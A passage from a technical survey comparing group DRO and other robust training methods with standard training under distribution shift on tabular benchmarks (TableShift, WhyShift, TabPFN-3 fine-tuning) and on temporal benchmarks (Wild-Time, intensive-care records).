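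The choice of metric changes which shifts look severe. In the original benchmark, HELOC had the second-largest accuracy gap, 22.6 points, and Childhood Lead had a gap of 5.1. In the newer results, which use ROC-AUC, Childhood Lead had the larger gap. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common each class is, so a model can still rank borrowers fairly well when its threshold for a "yes" is badly wrong. The two studies used different models, but the success of the label-frequency correction on HELOC also fits this explanation.

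Loza and colleagues used 37,548 training rows for Voting, about nine times as many as in the original task, so their Voting results are not comparable with earlier ones. Their conclusion that pretraining on real tables does not make a model more robust also needs caution, because they count Google's TabFM among the models pretrained on real tables while describing its training data as synthetic.

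Memory and computing limits also restrict such comparisons. Loza and colleagues report no Voting results for TabFM and LimiX because of the computation required, and Mitra can handle at most 10,000 training rows. *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests compressing the training rows before they enter the model. Compression did not reduce robustness on the two TableShift datasets where all methods could run. On others, some methods ran out of memory.

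Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Loza and colleagues included DRO, so their results update the comparison between types of model but not the one between training objectives, which still dates from 2023. In November 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms* still described rigorous tests of established tabular methods under controlled shifts as relatively rare. Researchers have begun to fine-tune foundation models with robust objectives, as in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026).

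## Other tabular tests, from worst-off subgroups to tabular foundation models

TableShift, by Gardner and colleagues, scored models by average accuracy in a new domain, whereas group DRO minimises the worst group's loss. Three other comparisons on tabular data used different tests. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022), by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, measured accuracy on the worst-off demographic subgroup, and ordinary tree models were competitive with DRO networks. WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark, sorted shifts by their cause, and DRO did not reliably do better on any kind. In October 2026, by contrast, group DRO raised the average worst-group accuracy of a tabular foundation model from 47.3% to 72.6%. Most of this disagreement seems to come from how each team defined its groups and what it measured.

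### Boosted trees and the worst-off subgroup

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets, including US census records, a national health survey, German credit applications and student grades from the University of Michigan. For each dataset they chose two binary attributes, such as race and sex, and crossed them to make four subgroups. The subgroups are not defined by the label, so non-white women, for example, include people with both high and low incomes.

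The DRO methods were group DRO, CVaR-DRO, chi-squared DRO and variants that ignore the examples with the highest losses as probable outliers. All trained plain neural networks. Each method's hyperparameter search combined the full grid of network settings with the method's own settings, so the robust methods were tried in many configurations. The outlier variants were not run on the Adult and census datasets because the search would have taken too much computation.

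Tree-based models did well on the worst-off subgroup, even compared with methods designed to protect it, and the best of them also did well on a range of other metrics. Robust models were more likely to do well on one metric and poorly on another.

Trees were also much less sensitive to their hyperparameters. The team removed values outside the range used by the best models, so that absurd settings would not distort the result, and ranked the remaining configurations by worst-group accuracy. Accuracy varied less for trees than for DRO networks, and the difference was larger than the 95% confidence intervals. Someone who can run only a few trials is therefore more likely to get close to the best result with trees.

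As in TableShift, the model and the objective both change, so the result supports trees as a default but is weaker evidence about the robust objective.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suggest why ordinary training coped so well on such data. They took five datasets that the tree study had also used, trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, for example, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret,

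(error of this model on the test group) / (lowest error of any XGBoost model on the test group) − 1.

The regret was small on all five datasets. A model fitted to one group performed nearly as well on the other as the best possible model, so there were few conflicts between the groups for a robust objective to resolve.

### Separating two kinds of change

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift to include shifts where this is not true. A dataset's distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). An input shift (X-shift) changes P(x), how common each input is, while a relation shift (Y|X-shift) changes P(y | x), how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose a model that predicts income is trained in California and used in another state. If that state has more old people, but people with the same recorded features earn the same, only the inputs have changed. If people with the same age, education,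 job and working hours earn less there, the relation has changed, and no single prediction rule can be best in both states.

To divide a model's loss of accuracy between the two, they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It compares the training and test data on inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the two input densities, this shared distribution has a density proportional to

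p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The loss of accuracy is then the sum of three changes: from the training inputs to the shared inputs, from the training labels to the test labels on the shared inputs, and from the shared inputs to the test inputs. The second change is the relation shift, and the first and third together are the input shift.

Suppose 80% of people in the training data are employees and 20% are self-employed, and these proportions are reversed in the test data. The shared distribution has equal shares of each. The model is right for 90% of employees and 80% of the self-employed in the training data, but for only 85% and 60% in the test data. Its accuracy is 88% on the training data and 85% on the shared inputs with training labels. It falls to 72.5% on the shared inputs with test labels, and to 65% on the test data. The relation shift accounts for 12.5 of the 23 points lost.

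With real data, p and q are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to guess which dataset a row came from. If both datasets are the same size, a training row with a 90% estimated chance of coming from the test data gets nine times the weight of one with a 10% chance.

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of training and test domains on which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, the relation shift caused more than half of the fall. They suspect that this shift comes from missing features. Unlike a photograph, which usually contains what is needed to label it, a census record omits much of what determines a person's income.

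### How DRO methods did under each kind of shift

The main comparison covers 22 methods in seven settings, with up to 200 configurations per method and setting. Five are forms of DRO: group DRO, CVaR-DRO, chi-squared DRO and outlier-resistant versions of the last two. All five train a plain network, and the search covered both the network's hyperparameters and those of the DRO method. Liu and colleagues selected models by average accuracy on held-out training-domain data, which can put group DRO at a disadvantage, as in TableShift.

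| Training to test domain | What the model predicts | Accuracy lost | Due to relation shift | Fit (R²) | DRO methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride exceeds 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | Competitive |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income is at least $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | Behind |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Person has moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | Competitive |
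| Nebraska to Louisiana | Person has public insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | Behind |
| California to Oregon | Road accident is severe | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | Behind |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Person has public insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | Behind |
| Younger to older Californians | Income is at least $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | Competitive |

The losses are for a tuned XGBoost model, in percentage points. R² measures how well a straight line predicts test-domain accuracy from training-domain accuracy across all configurations. The last column follows Liu and colleagues' description. They made the last setting artificially, by sampling mostly people under 25 for training and mostly older people for testing.

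DRO was competitive in two settings where the relation shift caused most of the loss and in the one setting where it caused none. So the type of shift did not predict DRO's rank in these settings, though there were only seven.

Group DRO's guarantee covers little of what changed in most of these settings. Its groups were the two sexes in the census tasks and hours of the day in the taxi and accident tasks. In the income task, the guarantee would cover Puerto Rico only if it and California differed just in their proportions of men and women. CVaR-DRO and chi-squared DRO are more flexible, because they can give extra weight to people such as Californian managers with low incomes. But they add weight wherever the loss is high, with no information about which labels will become more common.

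Liu and colleagues compared ways of selecting configurations for the shift from California to Puerto Rico. Three rules that use only Californian data gave similar results: average accuracy, worst-subgroup accuracy and the smallest difference between subgroups. Selecting by accuracy on a sample from Puerto Rico clearly improved both DRO networks and trees. This may be because, as the low R² values indicate, accuracy in the training domain only weakly predicts accuracy elsewhere, so a search using only training-domain data can easily pick the wrong configuration.

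Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy under shift as other methods. They probably did better in the test domain because they fitted the training domain better. Balancing the classes or groups while training XGBoost did not clearly improve its performance.

Changing the data worked better. Liu and colleagues compared models fitted to each place on the shared inputs and found that the relation between features and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Because language might matter in these jobs, they added English proficiency, taken from a census question, as a feature. This reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico from 10.3 to 2.1 points. It brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so the remedy depends on knowing what differs in the test domain.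 Adding 250 labelled examples from the affected part of Puerto Rico's population also helped more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### The enlarged benchmark of 2026

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the WhyShift comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. *Management Science* published it in 2026, and Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* as a benchmark of DRO methods across diverse types of shift.

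The larger study again found that relation shifts were the most common type and that robust methods did no better than standard ones. A DRO method's performance depended more on the type of model, such as LightGBM, and the hyperparameters than on the set of distributions or its radius. This is awkward for the field because DRO theory is mostly about the shape and radius of that set.

Li and colleagues provide a theoretical account of why the radius is hard to set. They study Wasserstein DRO, in which the set contains every distribution within a distance r of the training data, measured by how far the data would have to move. Their bound on the excess loss in the test domain has the form

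L × (distance from the set to the test distribution) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r,

where L limits how fast the loss can change. A larger radius brings the set closer to the test distribution but raises the penalty for guarding against shifts that do not happen. Standard training has no penalty, but pays for the full distance between the training and test distributions.

They illustrated the trade-off with a simulated shop that stocks two products and loses more from running out of the second. When DRO was given the size of the change in demand but not its direction, it lowered costs overall, but not for every direction. It led the shop to stock more of the second product, which could raise costs if demand grew mainly for the first.

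### Fine-tuning TabPFN-3 with estimated groups

The strongest positive result for DRO on tables comes from *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, in which Kim, Jo and Chae fine-tune TabPFN-3. Like TabPFN v2, TabPFN-3 takes the labelled training rows (the context) as input along with each new row. It gives the context rows attention weights that sum to 1, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight on rows with that label.

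Their method, DR-TFM, changes only how the model distributes this attention. If u is the vector that represents the new row and kᵢ the vector for context row i, the weight on row i is

exp(kᵢ · ũ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · ũ), with ũ = u ⊙ s(u).

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate, and s is a small network that sets how much each coordinate counts. Training updates the 8,320 parameters of s that respond to the new row, or 0.016% of the model's parameters.

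Kim, Jo and Chae illustrated the problem the method addresses with a simulation in which each example had a binary attribute and a binary label. In training, the two matched 90% of the time, so two of the four attribute-label groups each made up 45% of the data and the other two 5% each. In testing, they matched half the time, so all four groups were equally common. One input feature depended on the attribute, and a noisier one depended on the label. TabPFN-3 scored about 66% on average over the groups but about 31% on the worst.

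A possible reason is that the model attended less to context rows from the same group when the test example came from a rare group. The median share of attention on those rows was 23% for rare groups and 97% for common groups. After adaptation with group DRO, the medians were 56% and 64%.

Only the simulation uses the 90% imbalance and the balanced test set. The five main real datasets keep their natural make-up in both training and testing. They cover income (Adult), bank deposit subscriptions (Bank), credit-card default (Default), online purchases (Shoppers) and long taxi rides (Taxi). Kim, Jo and Chae paired the label with one binary attribute at a time, such as sex or marital status, to define four test groups. They recorded the lowest of the four accuracies and averaged it over each dataset's three or four attributes. This measure treats small and large groups equally.

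DR-TFM does not use these groups in training. It estimates its own in three steps:

1. The frozen TabPFN-3 turns each training row into a vector of 512 numbers.
2. Within each class, k-means clustering sorts the rows into clusters with similar vectors.
3. A score of how compact and separate the clusters are picks two, four, six or eight clusters per class.

Selecting by the score gave two clusters per class on every dataset, and so four estimated groups. The method then uses 70% of the training rows as context and computes the group losses on the other 30%. The group weights follow the usual group DRO updates, with the original adjustment for small groups. Model selection also uses the estimated groups, through worst-group accuracy on validation data.

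| Dataset | XGBoost, standard | TabPFN-3, standard fine-tuning | TabPFN-3, group DRO, estimated groups | Plain network, group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 52.6 | 48.6 | 67.9 | 73.9 |
| Bank | 33.9 | 41.8 | 80.1 | 75.5 |
| Default | 30.7 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Shoppers | 55.4 | 56.4 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Taxi | 57.6 | 58.9 | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 71.8 |

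The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three seeds. Both fine-tuned versions of TabPFN-3 update the same small network. Group DRO's gain of 25.2 points is far larger than the variation between seeds, and it appears on every dataset. The gain does not depend much on which parameters the fine-tuning updates. It was between 20.5 and 23.3 points across four other choices, from a small adapter on the inputs to the whole model.

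### Where the gain comes from

A plain network can achieve a gain of this size without a foundation model. It rose from 44.7% with standard training to 71.8% with group DRO and the true groups. The foundation model may help mainly by providing better estimates of the groups. GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters a plain network's features and then applies group DRO, reached 62.9%, almost ten points less than DR-TFM. Using the true groups would have raised DR-TFM by only 1.1 points.

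Knowing the groups is essential. Kim, Jo and Chae also fine-tuned the same small network with chi-squared DRO, which needs no groups. They set the radius with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives standard training. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, 47.2% at 0.6 and 37.8% at 0.4, and it fell slightly further at smaller values. Evidently, high individual losses did not identify the worst-off groups well.

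Balancing could explain most of the improvement, as it did on several earlier benchmarks. One of the baselines, Fair-TabICL, applies another foundation model, TabICL, without training it on the new task, and only chooses the context rows so that the true groups are balanced. It reached 72.0%, while TabICL with its usual context reached 47.5%. Fair-TabICL uses the true groups and DR-TFM does not, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gain over TabICL shows that large improvements are possible without adaptive weights.

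Balancing the classes alone appeared not to help. When Kim, Jo and Chae fine-tuned the whole of TabPFN-3 with a loss weighted by inverse class frequency, worst-group accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. This control may have been too weak, because the fine-tuning used a very low learning rate and may have barely changed the model's decisions. Extra weight on the rare class should normally raise accuracy on that class, and therefore the average over equally weighted groups, but that average was 73.7%, compared with 73.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

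Much of DR-TFM's gain could still come from predicting the rare class more often. Mean group accuracy rose from 73.3% to 79.3% because the worst group improved, while the average of the other three groups went from 82.0% to 81.6%. One would expect this pattern if accuracy rose in both rare-class groups and fell in both common-class groups. Comparing DR-TFM with standard TabPFN-3 at a lower decision threshold would test this explanation.

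Worst-group accuracy also depends on the number of clusters per class. It fell to 68.4% with four clusters instead of two, and to 61.4% with eight, which is still 14 points above standard fine-tuning.

### Smaller and less consistent gains on ACS Income

Results on ACS Income, a dataset of US census records, are more modest. Kim, Jo and Chae used data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. They first trained and tested within each state, then trained in one state and tested in another. They defined the test groups by combining the label with race or sex.

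| Training to test state | TabPFN-3, not fine-tuned | Group DRO, estimated groups | Group DRO, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 59.9 | 70.4 | 76.4 |
| Massachusetts | 77.0 | 70.9 | 79.3 |
| Michigan | 63.5 | 71.9 | 76.1 |
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6 | 69.7 | 78.0 |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9 | 66.4 | 76.4 |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1 | 68.8 | 76.3 |

With estimated groups, the average gain was 4.3 points within states and 4.2 between them. But models trained in Massachusetts got worse, by 6.1 points when tested there and 5.4 when tested in Michigan. Four other foundation models also lost accuracy in both of these settings. With true groups, group DRO helped in all six settings, so the estimated groups are the likely cause of the losses. Clusters of similar rows need not match the race and sex groups used to score the model.

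Massachusetts also had the least room for improvement, because its unadapted model already scored 77% on the worst group. The robust method helped most where standard training produced a model that did much worse on one group than on the others.

The tests between states show that the gain can carry over to a new domain, even though group DRO does not guarantee this. But these shifts were fairly mild. The unadapted model trained in Arizona scored about the same on its worst group in Massachusetts as in Arizona, so the low scores seem to have come more from differences between groups than from differences between states. The shift from California to Puerto Rico in WhyShift, where incomes followed a different pattern, was a harder test.

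### Why the results differ so much

The tree study left the label out of its groups, while Kim, Jo and Chae included it. This choice can determine whether the same robust model appears much better or slightly worse than a standard one. In Shoppers, about 85% of sessions end without a purchase. Suppose a standard model correctly classifies about 60% of purchases and 97% of other sessions, and a robust model about 83% and 89%. (These figures are hypothetical, but they match the published group averages for Shoppers.) If the groups include the label, the low accuracy on purchases rises by 23 points. If the groups are defined only by type of visitor, each contains both purchases and non-purchases, and accuracy in a group with the usual 85% share of non-purchases falls from about 91% to 88%.

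This also helps reconcile the results for trees. XGBoost and CatBoost averaged about 46% on the worst group in the tests of DR-TFM, no better than the foundation models before adaptation. Trees can be accurate for every demographic group overall and still miss most of the people in each group who default on a loan.

WhyShift also differs in how it tested and selected models. It measured average accuracy in a test domain where the relation between inputs and labels had usually changed, and it selected models by average accuracy too. On the five main datasets, Kim, Jo and Chae tested on data like the training data and selected models by worst-group accuracy over the estimated groups. Their test groups were present in training, though sometimes rare, so reweighting could solve the problem. In WhyShift, reweighting the Californian records cannot make up for a missing question about English.

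The large gain therefore supports using group DRO for known inequalities between groups defined partly by the label, but not for changes in how the inputs relate to the label. It is also unclear whether tree models could match DR-TFM, because the 30 baselines include XGBoost and CatBoost only with standard training, without balanced groups or an adjusted threshold.

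## Wild-Time and clinical records, training on the past and testing on the future

Most deployed models learn from past data and make predictions about later data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of this delay on six tasks and compared 13 training methods, including group DRO with spans of years as its groups. Group DRO had a lower average score than standard training on five of the tasks, though only two of the differences are clearly larger than the noise. Its one gain, in predicting deaths in hospital, is smaller than the variation between runs. Tests in 2022 on hospital records and in 2025 on four of the Wild-Time datasets also found no benefit. A 2025 method that weights individual examples improved predictions on later tabular data, but most of its gains are very small.

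### Six tasks split by date

| Task | What the model predicts | Training period | Test period | Score, training period | Score, test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Gender, from school portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| FMoW-Time | Land use, from satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
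| Mortality | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| HuffPost | News category, from headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| arXiv | Subject, from titles of research papers | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are for standard training, measured on held-out examples from the training period and on later examples. They are accuracies in per cent, except for mortality, which is scored by ROC-AUC × 100. The paper gives conflicting years for the FMoW-Time split, but its yearly image counts fit only the split shown here.

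Yao and colleagues kept only datasets that change gradually and on which standard training does much worse on later data. They left out a drug-discovery dataset because its performance drop was sudden and a rainfall dataset because it had almost no drop. For each remaining dataset, they tried several split dates and kept the one with the largest drop. As in WILDS, this selection favours alternatives to standard training.

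Each method has two scores for the test period. The average gives every year (or three-year block, for the hospital tasks) equal weight, and the worst-period score is the lowest score in any single year or block.

Yao and colleagues also trained standard models on data from all periods and tested them on the same later examples, to check whether those examples are simply harder. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 78.1% on HuffPost and from 45.9% to 52.1% on arXiv, so most of the drop on these tasks comes from the shift. They report the same conclusion for every task, but accuracy on readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2% when the model could learn from the later years, so the shift may not explain that task's drop.

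### Windows of years as groups

Group DRO needs groups, but a stream of dated examples has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues slid a window of L periods along the training data and treated each position as a group. A training set of T periods gives

T − L + 1 groups.

HuffPost has four training years and a window length of two, so its groups are 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. The windows overlap because the data change gradually, with no clear boundary between periods.

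Using overlapping windows as groups restricts which mixtures of years group DRO can treat as the worst case. The last HuffPost training year, 2015, appears only in the final window and supplies 55% of its headlines, so group DRO over these windows can give 2015 at most 55% of the weight. With single years as groups, it could give 2015 all of the weight, but neither grouping includes the 2016 distribution among its possible mixtures.

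Compared with group DRO without windows, the windows raised the average score on all six tasks, by 0.4 to 2.0 points.

### Two clear losses and one uncertain gain

| Task | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst period, standard | Worst period, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 (6.2) | 77.1 (1.7) | 63.1 (5.2) | 61.0 (1.8) |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 (0.3) | 43.9 (0.6) | 46.0 (0.8) | 36.6 (1.3) |
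| Readmission | 61.3 (3.5) | 56.1 (4.4) | 59.5 (3.7) | 53.1 (4.4) |
| Mortality | 72.9 (9.0) | 76.9 (4.7) | 65.8 (12.3) | 71.4 (6.8) |
| HuffPost | 70.4 (1.2) | 69.5 (0.5) | 68.7 (1.4) | 67.7 (0.8) |
| arXiv | 45.9 (1.0) | 39.1 (0.5) | 44.1 (1.1) | 37.2 (0.5) |

The brackets contain standard deviations over three runs. Group DRO's average shortfalls on FMoW-Time (10.2 points) and arXiv (6.9 points) are more than ten times the standard error of the difference. On Yearbook, readmission and HuffPost, the shortfalls are less than twice the standard error, so three runs are too few to establish that group DRO is worse.

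The 4.0-point gain on mortality is even less certain, with a standard error of 5.9 points. Three other methods also scored between 76.2 and 78.0 on this task. One of them, LISA, blends training examples that have the same label and does not use the windows. So even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with minimising the worst window's loss.

On all six tasks, Group DRO also did worse than standard training on held-out examples from the training period, so some of its later deficit existed before any shift. On arXiv, the shift widened the gap from 4.0 points in the training period to 6.9 points afterwards.

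Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 30% of the examples from each training period. Group DRO again trailed, by 11.1 points on FMoW-Time and 6.4 on arXiv, and its lead on mortality shrank to 2.2 points. The HuffPost results from this experiment are uninformative because every method scored below 16% on later headlines.

### How the windows affected FMoW-Time

The deficit on FMoW-Time is surprisingly large. In WILDS, group DRO used the same 76,863 training images, with each year as a group, and was at most 1.5 points behind standard training in any region.

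Part of the difference comes from how Yao and colleagues built the groups. When they used non-overlapping windows, group DRO's average rose from 43.9% to 48.7% and its worst-period score from 36.6% to 45.5%. It had trailed by 9.4 points in the worst period and 10.2 on average, so the change closed nearly all of the worst-period gap but less than half of the average gap.

The worst-period figure may be a misprint, because it is only 3.2 points below the average, while the gap is at least 6.5 points for every other method trained on the full FMoW-Time training period. The average suggests that the overlapping windows caused about half of the deficit, and the worst-period score suggests nearly all of it.

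One possible reason is that the windows changed how often the model trained on recent images. Group DRO samples equally from every window, however many images the window contains. The years 2010 to 2012 supply most of the training images, but they fall in only a few windows.

| Sampling | Share of samples from 2010–2012 | Share from 2012 | Average accuracy, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 28% | 54.1 |
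| Group DRO, windows without overlap | 42% | 13% | 48.7 |
| Group DRO, overlapping windows | 28% | 4% | 43.9 |

The shares are calculated from the yearly image counts and a three-year window, before the adaptive weights change them further. They are approximate because the formula gives nine overlapping windows, but the published settings list only three.

Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, though, because CORAL and IRM drew their samples in the same way. Removing the overlap between windows raised IRM's average by 4.7 points, about as much as group DRO's, but raised CORAL's by only 0.5. With overlapping windows, CORAL scored 49.4%, 5.6 points above group DRO. Group DRO's adaptive weights may have lowered its score further, since one difficult year raises the loss of every window that contains it.

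On the other five tasks, group DRO's average was 0.1 to 4.1 points lower without overlapping windows. Yao and colleagues therefore used overlapping windows in the main comparison, including on FMoW-Time, where the overlap worked badly.

### Tuning and conflicting figures

According to the main text, Yao and colleagues tuned every method by grid search on held-out data from the training period. This follows the rule against using future data to choose a model, but it favors models that fit the past well.

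The appendix suggests the search was narrow. For each task, it lists one network and one number of training steps, which most methods share. For group DRO, it lists only the learning rate and the number and length of the windows, with no step size for the group weights. On FMoW-Time, 3,000 steps with batches of 64 amount to two and a half passes through the training images, which may be too few for a method that adjusts its group weights during training.

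Yao and colleagues also write that they gave group DRO a strong L2 penalty, early stopping and the adjustment for small groups, as Sagawa and colleagues had done, but their settings for FMoW-Time specify no L2 penalty. If they did apply a strong one, it could help explain why group DRO reached only 46.6% on held-out images from the training years, compared with 58.1% for standard training.

The listed learning rate for group DRO, CORAL and IRM on Yearbook is 0.1, a hundred times the general setting of 0.001. A rate that high would normally disrupt training with the Adam optimizer, but group DRO correctly classified 96.0% of held-out portraits from the training years, so the entry may be a misprint. If the listed rate is correct, the Yearbook comparison was unequal.

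Two other scores are inconsistent. Group DRO's worst-period accuracy on readmission is 53.1% in three tables and 54.7% in a fourth. The 54.7% matches CORAL's score and is probably a copying error. In the experiment that mixes all periods, the Yearbook baseline for standard training is listed as 82.0%, which is another method's score, instead of 79.5%. Neither inconsistency changes which method came first.

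### Why the hardest past period may be a poor guide

Group DRO ignores the order of its groups. If each group is a single year, shuffling the years does not change the objective, so the extra weight can go to the oldest year as easily as to the most recent.

A change in vocabulary shows when this helps. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", which was first a popular keyword in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Suppose a model sees only one such phrase in each title and must predict the probability that the paper belongs to security. The true share of security papers was 50%, 30% and 10% in three past periods of equal size, and it is 5% in the next.

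Standard training predicts the average, 30%. Group DRO predicts 50%, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 in every period. Any other prediction would raise the loss in the first period. A model fitted only to the latest period predicts 10%. The table below gives each model's loss in the next period, for this history and for one with the opposite trend.

| Past shares, oldest first | Next share | Standard | Group DRO | Latest period only |
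|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 55% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Group DRO makes the same prediction whether the hardest period is the most recent or long past. It does worse than standard training when the hardest period is long past. It beats standard training when the hardest period is the most recent, but even then it does no better than the model fitted to the latest period.

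Real changes do not always continue in one direction. On Yearbook, models trained on portraits up to 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on portraits from 1981 to 1986.

### Learning the latest data last

The arXiv results fit this explanation. Yao and colleagues tested fine-tuning, which trains a model on each year in turn, ending with the most recent. It scored 50.3% on later titles, against 45.9% for standard training and 39.1% for group DRO. Three other methods that learn the years in order, with safeguards against forgetting earlier ones, scored between 50.2% and 50.4%.

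Fine-tuning was 2.4 points less accurate than standard training on held-out titles from the training years, but its gain on future titles was larger. Its last updates reflect the most recent use of words. Overlapping windows instead give more weight to the middle years, which belong to as many as four windows, than to the final year, which belongs to only one.

Fine-tuning on recent data did not always help. It scored 44.2% on FMoW-Time, almost ten points below standard training, and 63.4 on mortality, compared with 72.9. A model trained last on a single year can lose useful information from earlier years, especially when much of that information still applies.

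Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, retested group DRO on four of the datasets. For each year in the data, they trained a model on what was available by then and tested it on the following years, up to ten years ahead on Yearbook, three on HuffPost and six on the other two.

| Dataset | Average, standard | Average, group DRO | Worst year, standard | Worst year, group DRO |
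|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 92.1 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 79.8 |
| HuffPost | 69.4 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 64.6 |
| arXiv | 42.8 | 40.6 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| FMoW-Time | 32.8 | 30.8 | 27.8 | 26.1 |

The worst-year score is each model's lowest accuracy in the years ahead, averaged over all the models. Group DRO trailed on all four datasets by both measures. Its deficits on FMoW-Time and arXiv were about two points on average, much smaller than in the original test, so the large losses in that test depended partly on its design. The retest used the same kinds of networks as in 2022, so it does not show how group DRO would perform with newer ones.

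Madaan and colleagues mainly asked whether any method could beat a simple alternative, the latest model in a chain of yearly fine-tuning. They tried averaging the parameters of past models, shrinking the latest parameters towards zero, and projecting their recent change forwards, but none of these methods consistently beat the latest model.

Projecting the model forwards failed because past changes in the model did not reliably predict the next one. In a news summarisation task, Madaan and colleagues used future data, which would not be available in practice, to find the best size for the projected step. The best step was often smaller than the last observed change, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. They argue that progress depends on stating and testing assumptions about how the data change, since without any assumptions the future could differ from the past in any way.

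One way to use such an assumption is to weight examples by date. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds a fine-tuning step of this kind to models trained with the Wild-Time methods. On Yearbook, the step improved accuracy for many of the methods but left it about the same for group DRO.

Work from 2026 on the benchmark addresses other questions. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures for Yearbook and FMoW-Time that separate a model's adaptation from the difficulty of each year's data. The average and worst-period scores combine the two. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares types of network instead of training objectives.

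### Intensive care from 2008 to 2019

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, ran a more careful test on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, the database also used for Wild-Time's two hospital tasks. Using data available four hours after admission, their models predicted death within a week, a further stay of more than three days, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. The inputs included laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements, whereas the Wild-Time models used only diagnosis and treatment codes.

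They first measured how quickly a standard model goes out of date. The largest drop was for sepsis, where a model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC (the same measure as ROC-AUC) 0.090 lower on 2017–2019 data than a model trained on 2017–2019 data. They illustrated this drop by estimating the errors for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed, of 11 | False alarms, of 89 |
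|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

For the comparison with group DRO, Guo and colleagues trained on data from 2008–2016, treating each three-year block as a group, and tested on data from 2017–2019. They chose settings using held-out patients from 2014–2016, the block closest to the test period. They trained 20 networks for each method and task, compared with three in Wild-Time, so chance differences between runs affect their results much less.

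Neither group DRO nor any other method tested produced a substantially more robust model. The other methods included IRM, CORAL and several that also used unlabelled records from 2017–2019. Differences in AUROC from standard training ranged from −0.003 to 0.050 across methods and tasks. Guo and colleagues do not state which sign favours standard training, but given their conclusion, 0.050 is presumably a loss. Some methods did significantly better than standard training and others significantly worse, but all the differences were relatively small.

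For the robust methods, Guo and colleagues reused the network settings chosen for standard training and also searched over the strength of each method's effect. The search tended to select weak settings that hardly changed the training. They also tried stronger settings, which brought no gain, so the choice of weak settings does not explain the result.

Training on more recent data helped more. Using data from 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised the AUROC of standard training by up to 0.049, and using data from the test period, 2017–2019, raised it by up to another 0.071. A hospital cannot train on future records, but it can update its model regularly. Later research has also turned to pretraining. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* studies large networks that are pretrained on unlabelled hospital records and then adapted to a particular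 prediction task.

### DRO on tabular data from later dates

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, report better results for a new DRO method called ALSO. They tested it on 14 tabular datasets. Eight come from *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from industrial data such as delivery times, loan defaults and house prices, and are split chronologically into training, validation and test sets. The other six do not use time-based splits.

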